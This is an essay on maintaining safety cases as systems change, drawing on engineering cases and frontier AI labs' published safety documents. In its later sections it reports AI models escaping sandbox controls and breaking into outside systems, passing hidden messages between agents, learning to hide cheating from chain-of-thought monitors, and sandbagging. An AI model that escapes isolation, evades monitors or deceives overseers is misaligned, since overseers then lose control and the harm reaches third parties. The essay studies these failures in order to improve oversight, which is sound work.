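An architecture decision record explains one decision, but a lab about to release a model relies on many decisions, test results and assumptions. A change to any of them could undermine the lab's reasons for thinking the model is safe. Engineers who build reactors, railways and aircraft set out such reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and AI labs took an interest much later.

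Engineers normally write the first version of a safety case before the system goes into service, when some of the evidence is still a prediction. The system may then run for decades while people replace parts, rewrite software and find new uses for it. The safety case stays true only if somebody notices which of its reasons each change affects.

### What a safety case contains

For the infusion pump that must not deliver more than a set dose in an hour, the *claim* is that the pump will not give a patient an overdose. The *evidence* might be a report of 500 test runs in which the pump never exceeded its limit in millilitres. The *argument* is the reason the report supports the claim, for example that an hour at the maximum rate would still deliver a harmless dose. The *context* is where the claim applies, such as adult wards that use the drug at standard strength. An *assumption* is something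 the argument depends on but does not prove, such as nurses loading the right syringe.

If the hospital buys the drug at double strength, all 500 test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim. Nobody could see this from the test report alone. A safety case that states the drug's strength as context at least gives an engineer the chance to notice the problem.

*Change impact analysis* means working out which requirements, evidence and safety claims a change may invalidate. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, asked safety engineers at Rolls-Royce what made it difficult. Some changes looked too minor to matter. Others had indirect effects that were hard to follow through a long written document. Many safety cases also left their assumptions unstated, and engineers had to work hard to find them.

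Kelly and McDermid's remedy was to draw the argument as a diagram, using a system of boxes and arrows called *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). The arrows connect each claim to the evidence or smaller claims that support it, and to the context in which it holds. An engineer then handles a change in five steps:

1. Recognise that something has changed that could challenge the safety case.
2. Find the piece of evidence, context or requirement that the change affects.
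3. Follow the arrows to every claim that might fail as a result.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Make the repair, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

In the third step, doubt about a piece of evidence spreads to every claim that relies on it. A change of context spreads further, because it affects the claims stated in that context and all the smaller claims beneath them. The method deliberately marks too many claims as affected, and the engineer then decides which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid recommend that an engineer who decides there is no effect write down the reason, so that a later engineer can check it.

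The method's example is a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency and must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code put the slowest response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool, which makes the 2.7-second figure unreliable, but the tests still support the 5-second claim by a wide margin. The engineers could put off the repair, though the argument would be weaker in the meantime. If they rerun the analysis with a corrected tool and get 2.9 seconds, they update that figure and the main claim stands.

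This argument was robust because it had a wide safety margin, which Kelly and McDermid compare to a car's crumple zone, and two independent kinds of evidence.

### One changed training environment

An AI lab's safety case could include an argument like this invented one:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would reveal serious cheating. |
| Training claim | No training reward depended on the model's reasoning. |
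| Evidence for the training claim | In all 40 training environments, a marker placed in the reasoning never reached the reward code. |
| Monitor claim | The monitor recognises cheating that the reasoning reveals. |
| Evidence for the monitor claim | The monitor flagged 95 of 100 transcripts in which a model openly planned to cheat. |
| Assumption | The model does its difficult thinking in its written reasoning. |

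Halfway through training, an engineer gives the spreadsheet environment a new transcript format. The marker test for that environment ran on the old code, so its result no longer counts. The other 39 results still count, but the training claim covers every environment, so it is now unsupported, and so is the main claim that depends on it.

The monitor claim still holds, but it can't support the main claim on its own, whereas either of the reactor's two test results was enough to show a response within 5 seconds. The lab needs both of its claims because a monitor that recognises openly planned cheating is little use against a model that has learned not to mention it.

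The obvious repair is to run the marker test on the new code, which takes a few minutes. If the marker does not reach the reward code, the training claim is sound again. If it does, fixing the code isn't enough, because the model has already trained on rewards that depended on its reasoning. In the reactor example, the flaw was in the analysis and the reactor was unchanged, but here the model itself has changed. The lab could retrain from a copy of the model saved before the new format. It could look for evidence that the exposure did no harm, as OpenAI did by repeating the training of GPT-5.4 Instant. Or it could give up the main claim and restrict what the model is allowed to do.

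The engineer should also check whether any of the other 39 environments use the new transcript code, because the error that exposed Mythos's reasoning affected several kinds of environment. If she decides that the others are unaffected, recording why would help whoever later moves them to the new format.

All of this depends on the first step. The safety case leads its readers to the spreadsheet environment, but someone editing that environment may not know the safety case exists. A safety case is a very good way to record reasons, and Kelly and McDermid's method can keep them current. But the code also has to point to the safety case, so that people find the reasons when they change it.

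Kelly and McDermid warn that one piece of evidence can depend on another even if the diagram has no arrow between them. For example, the lab might have chosen the monitor's 100 test transcripts from an earlier model trained in the same environments. If those environments had been leaking for months, the earlier model's most careful cheating would be missing from the sample, and the 95% figure would be too high.

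### An assumption left over from Ariane 4

A change of context is easy to miss because the code can stay the same. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 in the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement.

The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables at risk of overflowing in such conversions. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That worked for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the value overflowed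 and the unit shut down. The backup unit offered no protection because it was running the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier.

In safety-case terms, the claim was that the value would never overflow, and the context was Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5's new flight path should have called the claim into question immediately, but the project partners had agreed to leave its trajectory data out of the unit's requirements, so there was nothing to check the claim against. The reason for leaving the three variables unprotected no longer held for Ariane 5, and it was also hard to find. The board found no justification in the source code, and it thought the sheer volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

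The failed calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for a while so that controllers could quickly restart the countdown after a late halt. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need this feature. The board presumed that the engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. Uncertainty about old code may have led them to keep a line they should have removed, though people more often blame lost reasons when someone deletes a line that mattered.

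### How often engineers analyse changes

*An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (De la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) asked people who work on safety-critical systems how they deal with changes. The researchers advertised the survey mainly in LinkedIn groups and on mailing lists between November 2013 and January 2014, and received 97 valid responses from 28 countries. Aerospace was the most common field.

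About 51% of respondents had carried out impact analysis in most or all of their projects when a new system changed during development. Only about 23% had done so that often when a system changed during maintenance, and 24% had never done so. The lower maintenance figures don't necessarily mean that more changes went unanalysed, because the survey measured how often respondents had dealt with each situation. Someone who only builds new aircraft would answer "never" for maintenance without having neglected anything. Missed analysis would be especially worrying during maintenance, when the original engineers are most likely to have left.

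In the survey, 29% of respondents said changes had affected their safety cases in few projects or none, and about 48% said in most or all. The survey did not directly ask how often people updated their safety cases. De la Vara and colleagues expected safety cases to be affected more often, because a safety case refers to so many other documents that a change to one of them will often matter. They also found no strong correlation between how often other documents triggered an analysis and how often safety cases were affected.

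One possible explanation for this is that some teams write the safety case last, after most changes have already happened. Another is that some changes don't affect it. De la Vara and colleagues also suspected that many practitioners were not managing their safety cases well. They point out that writing the safety case last can encourage confirmation bias. A team with a finished product has a strong incentive to conclude that it is safe.

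Most of the work was manual. For changes to safety cases, 56% of respondents analysed the impact with no automation, for instance by reading documents and asking colleagues. For changes to assumptions and operating conditions, the kind of change that destroyed Ariane 5, the share was 68%, the highest of the 14 kinds of document in the survey. For source code it was 32%.

The table gives the share of respondents who met each of the most frequent difficulties in most or all of their projects.

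| Difficulty | Share of 90 respondents |
|---|---|
| Insufficient tool support | 50% |
| Estimating the effort that a change requires | 47% |
| Too many documents and other items to trace | 41% |
| Links between items too coarse to show the consequences | 38% |
| Too few links between items | 37% |
| Determining the effect of a change on safety | 33% |
| Evaluating the consequences takes a long time | 32% |
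| No systematic process | 31% |

People with more years of experience or more projects behind them reported these difficulties only slightly less often. More automation was not clearly associated with fewer difficulties. When asked what would improve matters, 51 of 76 respondents mentioned better information and 27 mentioned tools.

One respondent described links that connected two items without explaining why, which made it hard to know whether a change had undermined the justification. A safety case can therefore lose the design rationale it was supposed to preserve. An engineer who sees an arrow from "40 marker tests" to "no reward depended on the reasoning" knows to check something, but she also needs to know why the lab cares about the marker. Otherwise she might accept a new test that only checks whether the environment runs.

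### Why the tools flag too much

*Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima) reviewed 65 papers published between 2000 and 2020 and found that researchers had proposed 26 approaches to keeping a safety case up to date. In industry, though, safety engineers were still updating safety cases by hand, which was expensive and led to mistakes.

Most of the approaches flag more of the safety case than the change affects. A tool may record that a claim relies on a certain file, but not which part of the file matters, so it flags the claim even when somebody corrects a spelling mistake in a comment. For safety, a false alarm is better than a missed problem, and Kelly and McDermid flagged too much on purpose. But each alarm takes time to check, and an engineer who has dismissed thirty in a week will probably check the next one less carefully. The approaches without false alarms handle only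 particular kinds of change or system. One treats every change as a change in the failure rate of a hardware component, which would be no help when a transcript format changes.

The tools can also flag too little. Of the 26 approaches, 15 find only the parts of the safety case that a change affects directly and do not follow the effects through the rest of the argument. In the spreadsheet example, such a tool would flag the marker test and leave the engineer to work out that the claim about the monitor was in doubt. Nine approaches give no guidance on how to update the safety case once the engineer knows what is wrong.

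Cârlan and colleagues knew of no approach that handled a change to a contextual assumption. When an engineer learns that such an assumption has changed, they have to check by hand every part of the argument that depends on it. Language models may have made this easier since 2020, because they can find most of the earlier decisions that a new one relies on. But a model can only check the assumptions that somebody gives it. To catch the mistaken assumption in Ariane 5, it would have needed the rocket's trajectory as well as the software from Ariane 4.

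### The Nimrod safety case

Updating a safety case doesn't help if it was wrong to begin with. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent review and published its report in 2009.

The danger had built up through modifications that each had a purpose but together put a source of fuel near a source of ignition. The original aircraft, from about 1969, had a duct that carried very hot air. About ten years later engineers added a cooling system that extended the hot ductwork, and about ten years after that they fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached the hot duct.

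BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft had drawn up a safety case for it in the years before the accident, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Drawing it up was an ideal opportunity to trace three decades of changes. Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors and said that it had missed the key dangers. BAE had handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and about 30% "unclassified". The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been flying for so long.

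That assumption did more damage than any missing arrow in a diagram could have. An engineer who already believes the conclusion can write "no effect" at each of Kelly and McDermid's five steps. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what an organisation has already decided.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the safety case but rename it the "risk case" and make it shorter and easier to understand. The Ministry of Defence rejected the new name. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a different kind of risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous, for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that industry has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that those risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. This is a weak objection to the AI proposal. Someone whose job was to argue that the Nimrod was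 dangerous would at least have had a reason to ask about the open hazards.

### Safety cases for AI models

Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argued for using safety cases at labs that develop the most capable models. A lab could use a safety case to make a high-stakes decision, such as whether to release a model, and a regulator could use it to judge whether the lab had met its safety requirements. Many labs already have a general policy for managing serious risks. A safety case would apply to one system, and the lab could use it to explain how it had followed its policy, including the parts that call for judgement. Buhl and colleagues also thought that writing the argument out was a useful way to test it.

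Such a test has already worked in at least one case. Anthropic corrected its sabotage report because METR asked about training pressure on Claude Opus 4's reasoning. Somebody then had to address an assumption that had been vague inside the company, and it helped a great deal that the question came from outside.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, where Kelly and McDermid developed their method. They think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. Safety engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. They argue that most of the AI literature is about whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft is safe to fly because its designers took precautions from the beginning, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

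The comparison with aircraft is not entirely fair. Aircraft designers choose the shape of a wing and can calculate how it will behave, but nobody chooses a language model's behaviour so directly, so its safety case has to rely more on tests of the finished model. Still, the rule against CoT grading shows why Feakins and colleagues have a point. In OpenAI's experiment, the model that had learned to hide its cheating looked better to the monitor than the one that cheated openly. A lab that examined only the finished model might take its clean reasoning as a good sign. To interpret that reasoning, the lab needs to know what the reward code could read during training.

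The AI researchers Feakins and colleagues criticise have partial answers. Clymer and colleagues focus their influential framework on release decisions but note that labs could adapt it to decide whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss maintaining a safety case throughout a system's life. Hilton and colleagues go further and suggest separate safety cases for different stages, such as the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues reply that this breaks up what should be a single assessment, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

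Dividing the argument seems reasonable as long as the parts refer to each other. One practitioner in de la Vara's survey suggested modular safety cases as a way to make changes easier to analyse. The team that trains a model could maintain the claim that no reward depended on the model's reasoning, and the release team could cite that claim in its own argument. If the training team later found that some reward had depended on the reasoning, it would know to tell the release team. Without the citation, the release team might keep relying on a claim that the training team had withdrawn.

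Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has made a more basic criticism. As Feakins and colleagues describe it, he thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that labs should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is true, but the Nimrod safety case was also meant to be a proper one, and it fell short. Greenblatt's worry applies most strongly when a lab writes the argument late, wants to release the model, and has nobody independent to challenge the argument. A lab can address all three problems, though the desire to release the model will always be difficult to counter.

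### What the labs have adopted

By October 2026, the argument that safety cases should cover development had gained support outside York. That month, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing them. AISI wants to help labs develop better practices and says it is not trying to impose requirements.

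OpenAI had reached a similar view a few weeks before. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity. It was still developing a framework to turn its guidelines into a settled procedure.

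This partly answers the criticism from Feakins and colleagues, since it concerns training as well as release. The words "before continuing" also matter, because the spreadsheet engineer changed her environment halfway through training. If the lab had checked the safety case only at the beginning, it would have missed that change.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to the public. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

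Each move between stages changes the context. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model and monitoring it, because it does not yet trust the model's behaviour to prevent harm. A model that staff use in their work can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Evidence that the model could not escape from an isolated computer is of little use in predicting what it will do with this access. OpenAI therefore tests the model's behaviour and how easy it is to monitor before giving it this access, and then depends more on the model's alignment and on software that blocks dangerous actions. Ariane 5's developers needed a similar review when they moved the old software to a new rocket.

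The stages would not catch every change, because engineers alter a great deal within each one. An incident in July 2026 shows how an assumption about isolation can fail during research. In a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It did this partly through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software components and gave the model a route to the internet. The model also wrote files there to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate. People had presumably thought of Artifactory as a source of software. A safety case that listed it as a connection between the agents might have prompted somebody to ask what else the agents could do with it.

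In September, another research agent reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. These layers apply Kelly and McDermid's advice about diverse evidence to the safeguards themselves. If a configuration mistake opens one layer, the other still gives some support to the claim that the model cannot reach the internet.

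OpenAI has also built a central control system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, 日本時事新聞 reports. The system acts on the servers that run the model, so it works whether or not a researcher's own program has a stop function. A researcher can rewrite that program without weakening the evidence that OpenAI can stop the output. The training claim in the spreadsheet example is more fragile because its evidence depends on the code of all 40 environments. A lab could make it less fragile by removing the reasoning at one point that every transcript must pass through, leaving one piece of code to watch closely instead of 40.

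An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or six months' worth of further training and other improvements. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power. These triggers are sensible for detecting dangerous new capabilities, but neither would apply if an engineer let a grader read the model's chain of thought, a change that can be made in an afternoon with no added computing power. To catch that change, a lab would need a trigger tied to the assumption that graders do not read the chain of thought, so that any change to the code that handles transcripts made the lab review its claim about the model's reasoning.

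## What reasons do AI labs' published documents keep?

A safety case can stay inside the company that wrote it, but AI labs also publish a good deal about how they train and release their models. Anyone can still read a published reason after the person who worked it out has left, and outsiders can hold the lab to it. However, labs write these documents mostly for customers, regulators and critics, so an engineer who wonders why a piece of training code exists will often not find the answer there.

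### What each document records

Researchers at Google proposed the *model card* in 2019 as a short description of a model's intended uses and test results. A *system card* is longer and covers both the model and its safeguards. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long and includes a section on how Anthropic decided who could use the model.

A *risk report* covers a lab's most important models at a given date. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months and explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The policy is a *safety framework*, which sets out what a lab will do as its models become capable of certain kinds of harm. A *behaviour specification*, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how a model should act.

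If a lab uses a filter to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, each of its published documents might mention the filter differently.

| Document | Mainly records | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Results | The model refused 97% of test requests about biological weapons. |
| System card | Results and the release decision | We tested the filter for three weeks and released the model with it switched on. |
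| Risk report | Reasons | The risk is low because an attacker would need many long conversations, and the filter would probably block some of them. |
| Safety framework | Decisions made in advance | Any model that could help a beginner make such a weapon must have a filter. |
| Behaviour specification | Rules for the model | The model should refuse to help, whatever reason the user gives. |

In practice the documents overlap, and system cards often give reasons too. But an engineer wouldn't normally learn from any of the five which of the company's own programs may skip the filter. That information is in code, configuration files and internal messages, which labs rarely publish.

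Even a published document can be a shortened version of an internal one. METR, the evaluation organisation that questioned Anthropic about Claude Opus 4, later reviewed part of the company's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence that the public never saw: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

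### How much companies disclose

In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The architects in Tang's survey similarly neglected weaknesses. Most of the model cards described small models by individual developers, though, so they are weak evidence of what the leading labs write today.

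*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, among the lowest scores in the index's history. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the two companies shared no information about the risks of their models or what they did to reduce them. A company that discloses neither can't have published its reasons for choosing a safeguard.

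A high transparency score wouldn't guarantee good reasons either. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, Anthropic earned a point for how it tells users that their data goes into training, and it could have earned that point without explaining why it trains on the data.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed much more than the other nine. The gap was widest for information about how they build their models, where the four averaged around five times as many points. Business customers may ask more questions. Stanford HAI concluded that disclosure depends mostly on each company's own priorities, so a company can stop disclosing when its priorities change.

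### Reasons, changes and redactions at two labs

Anthropic's documents on Mythos Preview give reasons for several safeguards. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's behaviour before staff could use it widely, because it worried that such a capable model might damage the company's own systems. It had not done this for any earlier model. It then offered the finished model only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction, so somebody who later looked for the reason in the policy would not find it and would have to know to check the system card.

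The separate risk update on Mythos explains which failures each check is meant to catch. One worry is that a model might learn during training to write code that merely passes the tests, and then do the same for customers. Anthropic screened training environments for flaws that could teach this behavior, and monitored training in case the screening missed any. It admitted that it had not measured how well the screening worked, and that some faulty environments had got through. A later engineer would need to know this before deciding that the screening was enough and removing the monitoring.

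The update is less helpful on what had changed since the previous model. Anthropic wrote that its monitoring had improved since Claude Opus 4.6, but the changelog at the front lists edits to the document itself. Those edits can still be important. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its staff had tested one key component of the training monitor. Readers of the original might have thought they had tested the whole system. A changelog can also point to a change in a safeguard. Two days after publishing the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic noted that an earlier version had described the initial version of one set of safeguards.

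Anthropic redacted parts of the Mythos update because they could have helped people misuse the model or would have revealed commercial secrets. One redaction affects an important argument. Anthropic reasoned that earlier Claude models would have shown warning signs if they had dangerous goals, and that it had developed Mythos similarly enough for this to be some evidence about Mythos too. A footnote there marks content removed to protect the company's intellectual property. Outsiders can see the reason, but they may be missing the details they would need to judge how similarly the models were developed.

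Redaction can affect employees as well. Anthropic used to promise that all staff with regular clearance could read its risk reports in full. In July 2026 it reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a minimally redacted version for everyone else. It said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That seems reasonable, but an engineer without full access could be working on code whose safety reasons she isn't allowed to read.

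In April 2026, OpenAI restated the reason for its rule about chains of thought. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI aims to avoid putting "strong optimization pressure" directly on the reasoning, so that it stays useful for monitoring. They also promised to report the monitorability of new reasoning models for as long as this remains an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. Including the condition under which a commitment would end makes it easier to keep current.

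But the word "strong" makes the rule hard to apply. An engineer who had only this public sentence couldn't tell whether the accidental grading of GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning, which OpenAI disclosed the following month, broke the rule.

OpenAI was clearer about why it changed how it measures monitorability. In some of its tests, researchers run each problem 30 times normally and 30 times with an added influence, such as a hint towards a wrong answer. They subtract the rate of a behaviour in the normal runs from its rate in the influenced runs. A monitor should be able to tell from the model's reasoning when the influence has worked. OpenAI's earlier method kept every problem where the difference was above zero. But if the influence has no effect, roughly half of the differences will still be above zero by chance, and the monitor is penalised for missing an effect that didn't exist.

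OpenAI's earlier scoring method had made a model look less monitorable late in training on a test for *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly. When the researchers read samples, they found that many wrong answers were probably ordinary mistakes. Their new method uses 60% of the runs to choose which problems to keep and the other 40% to calculate the score, so the same lucky runs can't affect both. After about 600 steps of training, OpenAI could not report a score because too few problems qualified.

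OpenAI also added results from the new method to its existing system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3. Otherwise, a reader comparing an old card with a new one could have mistaken a change in method for a change in the models. Guan and colleagues explained that they left out of the release a set of tests that relied on private or restricted data.

### When the published record is wrong

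A lab can publish a good reason for a safeguard without noticing that the safeguard is switched off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), this happened at Anthropic. In May 2025 the company began releasing models with filters that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

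The cause was a flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could have found the problem by reviewing the logs. Anthropic later had one of its models search every message from the contractors and its own teams on the platforms, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clear misuse. The lapse therefore probably did little harm, though this conclusion relies on the model having flagged anything dangerous in the first pass.

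Anthropic had published a reason that shows why this lapse was dangerous. When it narrowed its security rules in May 2025, it explained in the policy's changelog that, for biological weapons, it worried mainly about large numbers of people using unguarded models and less about a few employees stealing one. That same month, the contractor platforms began giving tens of thousands of people access to unguarded models. The explanation was public and current, but the person who set the flag probably had no reason to read a changelog about security standards.

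The February 2026 risk report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August, Anthropic corrected this and raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Without the correction, readers would have kept relying on the old report. Anthropic also promises in its policy either to keep its practices in line with its risk reports or to report noteworthy differences. But it can report only the differences it knows about, and in this case it had believed its description was accurate.

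Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out the argument about misaligned models as eight numbered claims, much like a safety case. It also reveals more accidents. In thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentator who read all 186 pages quotes new estimates of how often Anthropic trained models on attempts in which the reward code could see the chain of thought:

| Model | Share of training episodes affected |
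|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% Anthropic gave in April, perhaps because the company had counted some episodes it didn't later train on. The figure for Opus 4.6 is far below the 8% Redwood Research had attributed to it. But thezvi describes the new estimates as lower bounds, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone. Fable 5 came out two months after Anthropic publicly described the problem in Mythos Preview.

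Training on Anthropic's published research transcripts of deceptive models probably led early versions of Claude Opus 4 to imitate a deceptive AI, and the company later repeated the mistake. It had tried to keep the transcripts out of training by marking them with special text so that developers would know not to use them, but other websites had already copied the unmarked versions. Its filters had also been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing, and different teams had misunderstood what the filters were supposed to do. Anthropic now suspects that every model it has released with training data from after December 2024 learned from some of the transcripts.

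This was a silent drop despite very good documentation. Anthropic had explained publicly why the transcripts were harmful, and the explanation was still correct, but nobody had checked whether the filters were removing the transcripts.

The August report also includes a review by Claude. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft left anything out. After 24 minutes, Claude called the report candid overall but objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. Claude also mentioned that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk level for misaligned models from very low to low. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but the objection is specific and Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

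When Anthropic repeated the new risk level in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it gave the official reason: greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A summary of the argument for keeping the old level would also have helped anyone who revisits the decision, as the rejected option does in a decision record.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known change to a safety framework concerns Anthropic's promise to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its models improved faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment.

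In the first major revision of the policy, in October 2024, Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards but relaxed some of the rules around it. For example, it now required a full round of tests every six months instead of every three. In the changelog, Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had made teams test often at the expense of testing well. On a separate web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that its latest tests had finished three days late. Both explanations may be true, but a reader of the changelog alone would not learn that Anthropic had missed the three-month deadline just before extending it.

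Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, call this the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the industry should do, and it no longer commits to following the industry recommendations if other labs don't.

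This was a deliberate reversal, and Anthropic (2026) explained some of its thinking in an announcement published the same day. The introduction to the policy still contains the main argument, that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

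The record is weakest in the changelog, where a reader tracing Anthropic's promise to pause from version to version would naturally look. The entry for version 3.0 describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the explanation elsewhere. Anthropic's web page has marked-up comparisons with the previous version for several small updates, but not for this one. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable, but one sentence saying that the company had withdrawn the promise would have been enough.

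Critics mostly objected to the decision, not to how Anthropic recorded it. The commentator thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. One critic, commenting under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The critic said they had presented it as the explicit commitment to judge Anthropic by, unlike any vaguer promises the company might have made about not advancing AI capabilities.

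*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a different view of what the policy was for. Its writer worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. As the writer remembers it, one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards because falling short of their own standard would be embarrassing. That could work even if the promise was not absolute. The two sides therefore disagree about the reason for the original rule as well as about its removal. Anthropic could replace a rule meant to create urgency with published goals, as it has done, but competition is a poor reason to remove a rule meant to stop the company from giving in to competition.

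The new reason depends partly on a prediction, since Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. In an appendix, Anthropic says it would still delay development if it had a clear lead over its competitors in building highly capable models, or strong evidence that all relevant competitors have good safety measures. These conditions work like the "Reopen if" entry in a decision record, but Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether either one is met.

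Anthropic can still pause without a promise, and it added a sentence to version 3.1 to make that clear. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay is six weeks, but Amodei might extend it if progress is unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This is some evidence that the company still takes the original concern seriously, but it is a much smaller step than the old promise described, because delaying a release does not stop training.

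Smaller edits to a framework can matter too. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for models that could help create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The reason given in the changelog is that the new wording better matches the threat Anthropic is concerned about. According to The Next Web's description of the August risk report, Anthropic thinks its models may give significant help to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold.

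The new threshold may well be better, because a model that saves an expert some time is less frightening than one that replaces the expert. However, the changelog entry omits that the new wording may affect whether existing models meet the threshold. Thezvi argues that a lab should need much stronger grounds to loosen a rule when one of its models is close to triggering it, because people in a hurry to release something will always find a reason to loosen it. A useful entry would have listed which current models met the old threshold and which met the new one.

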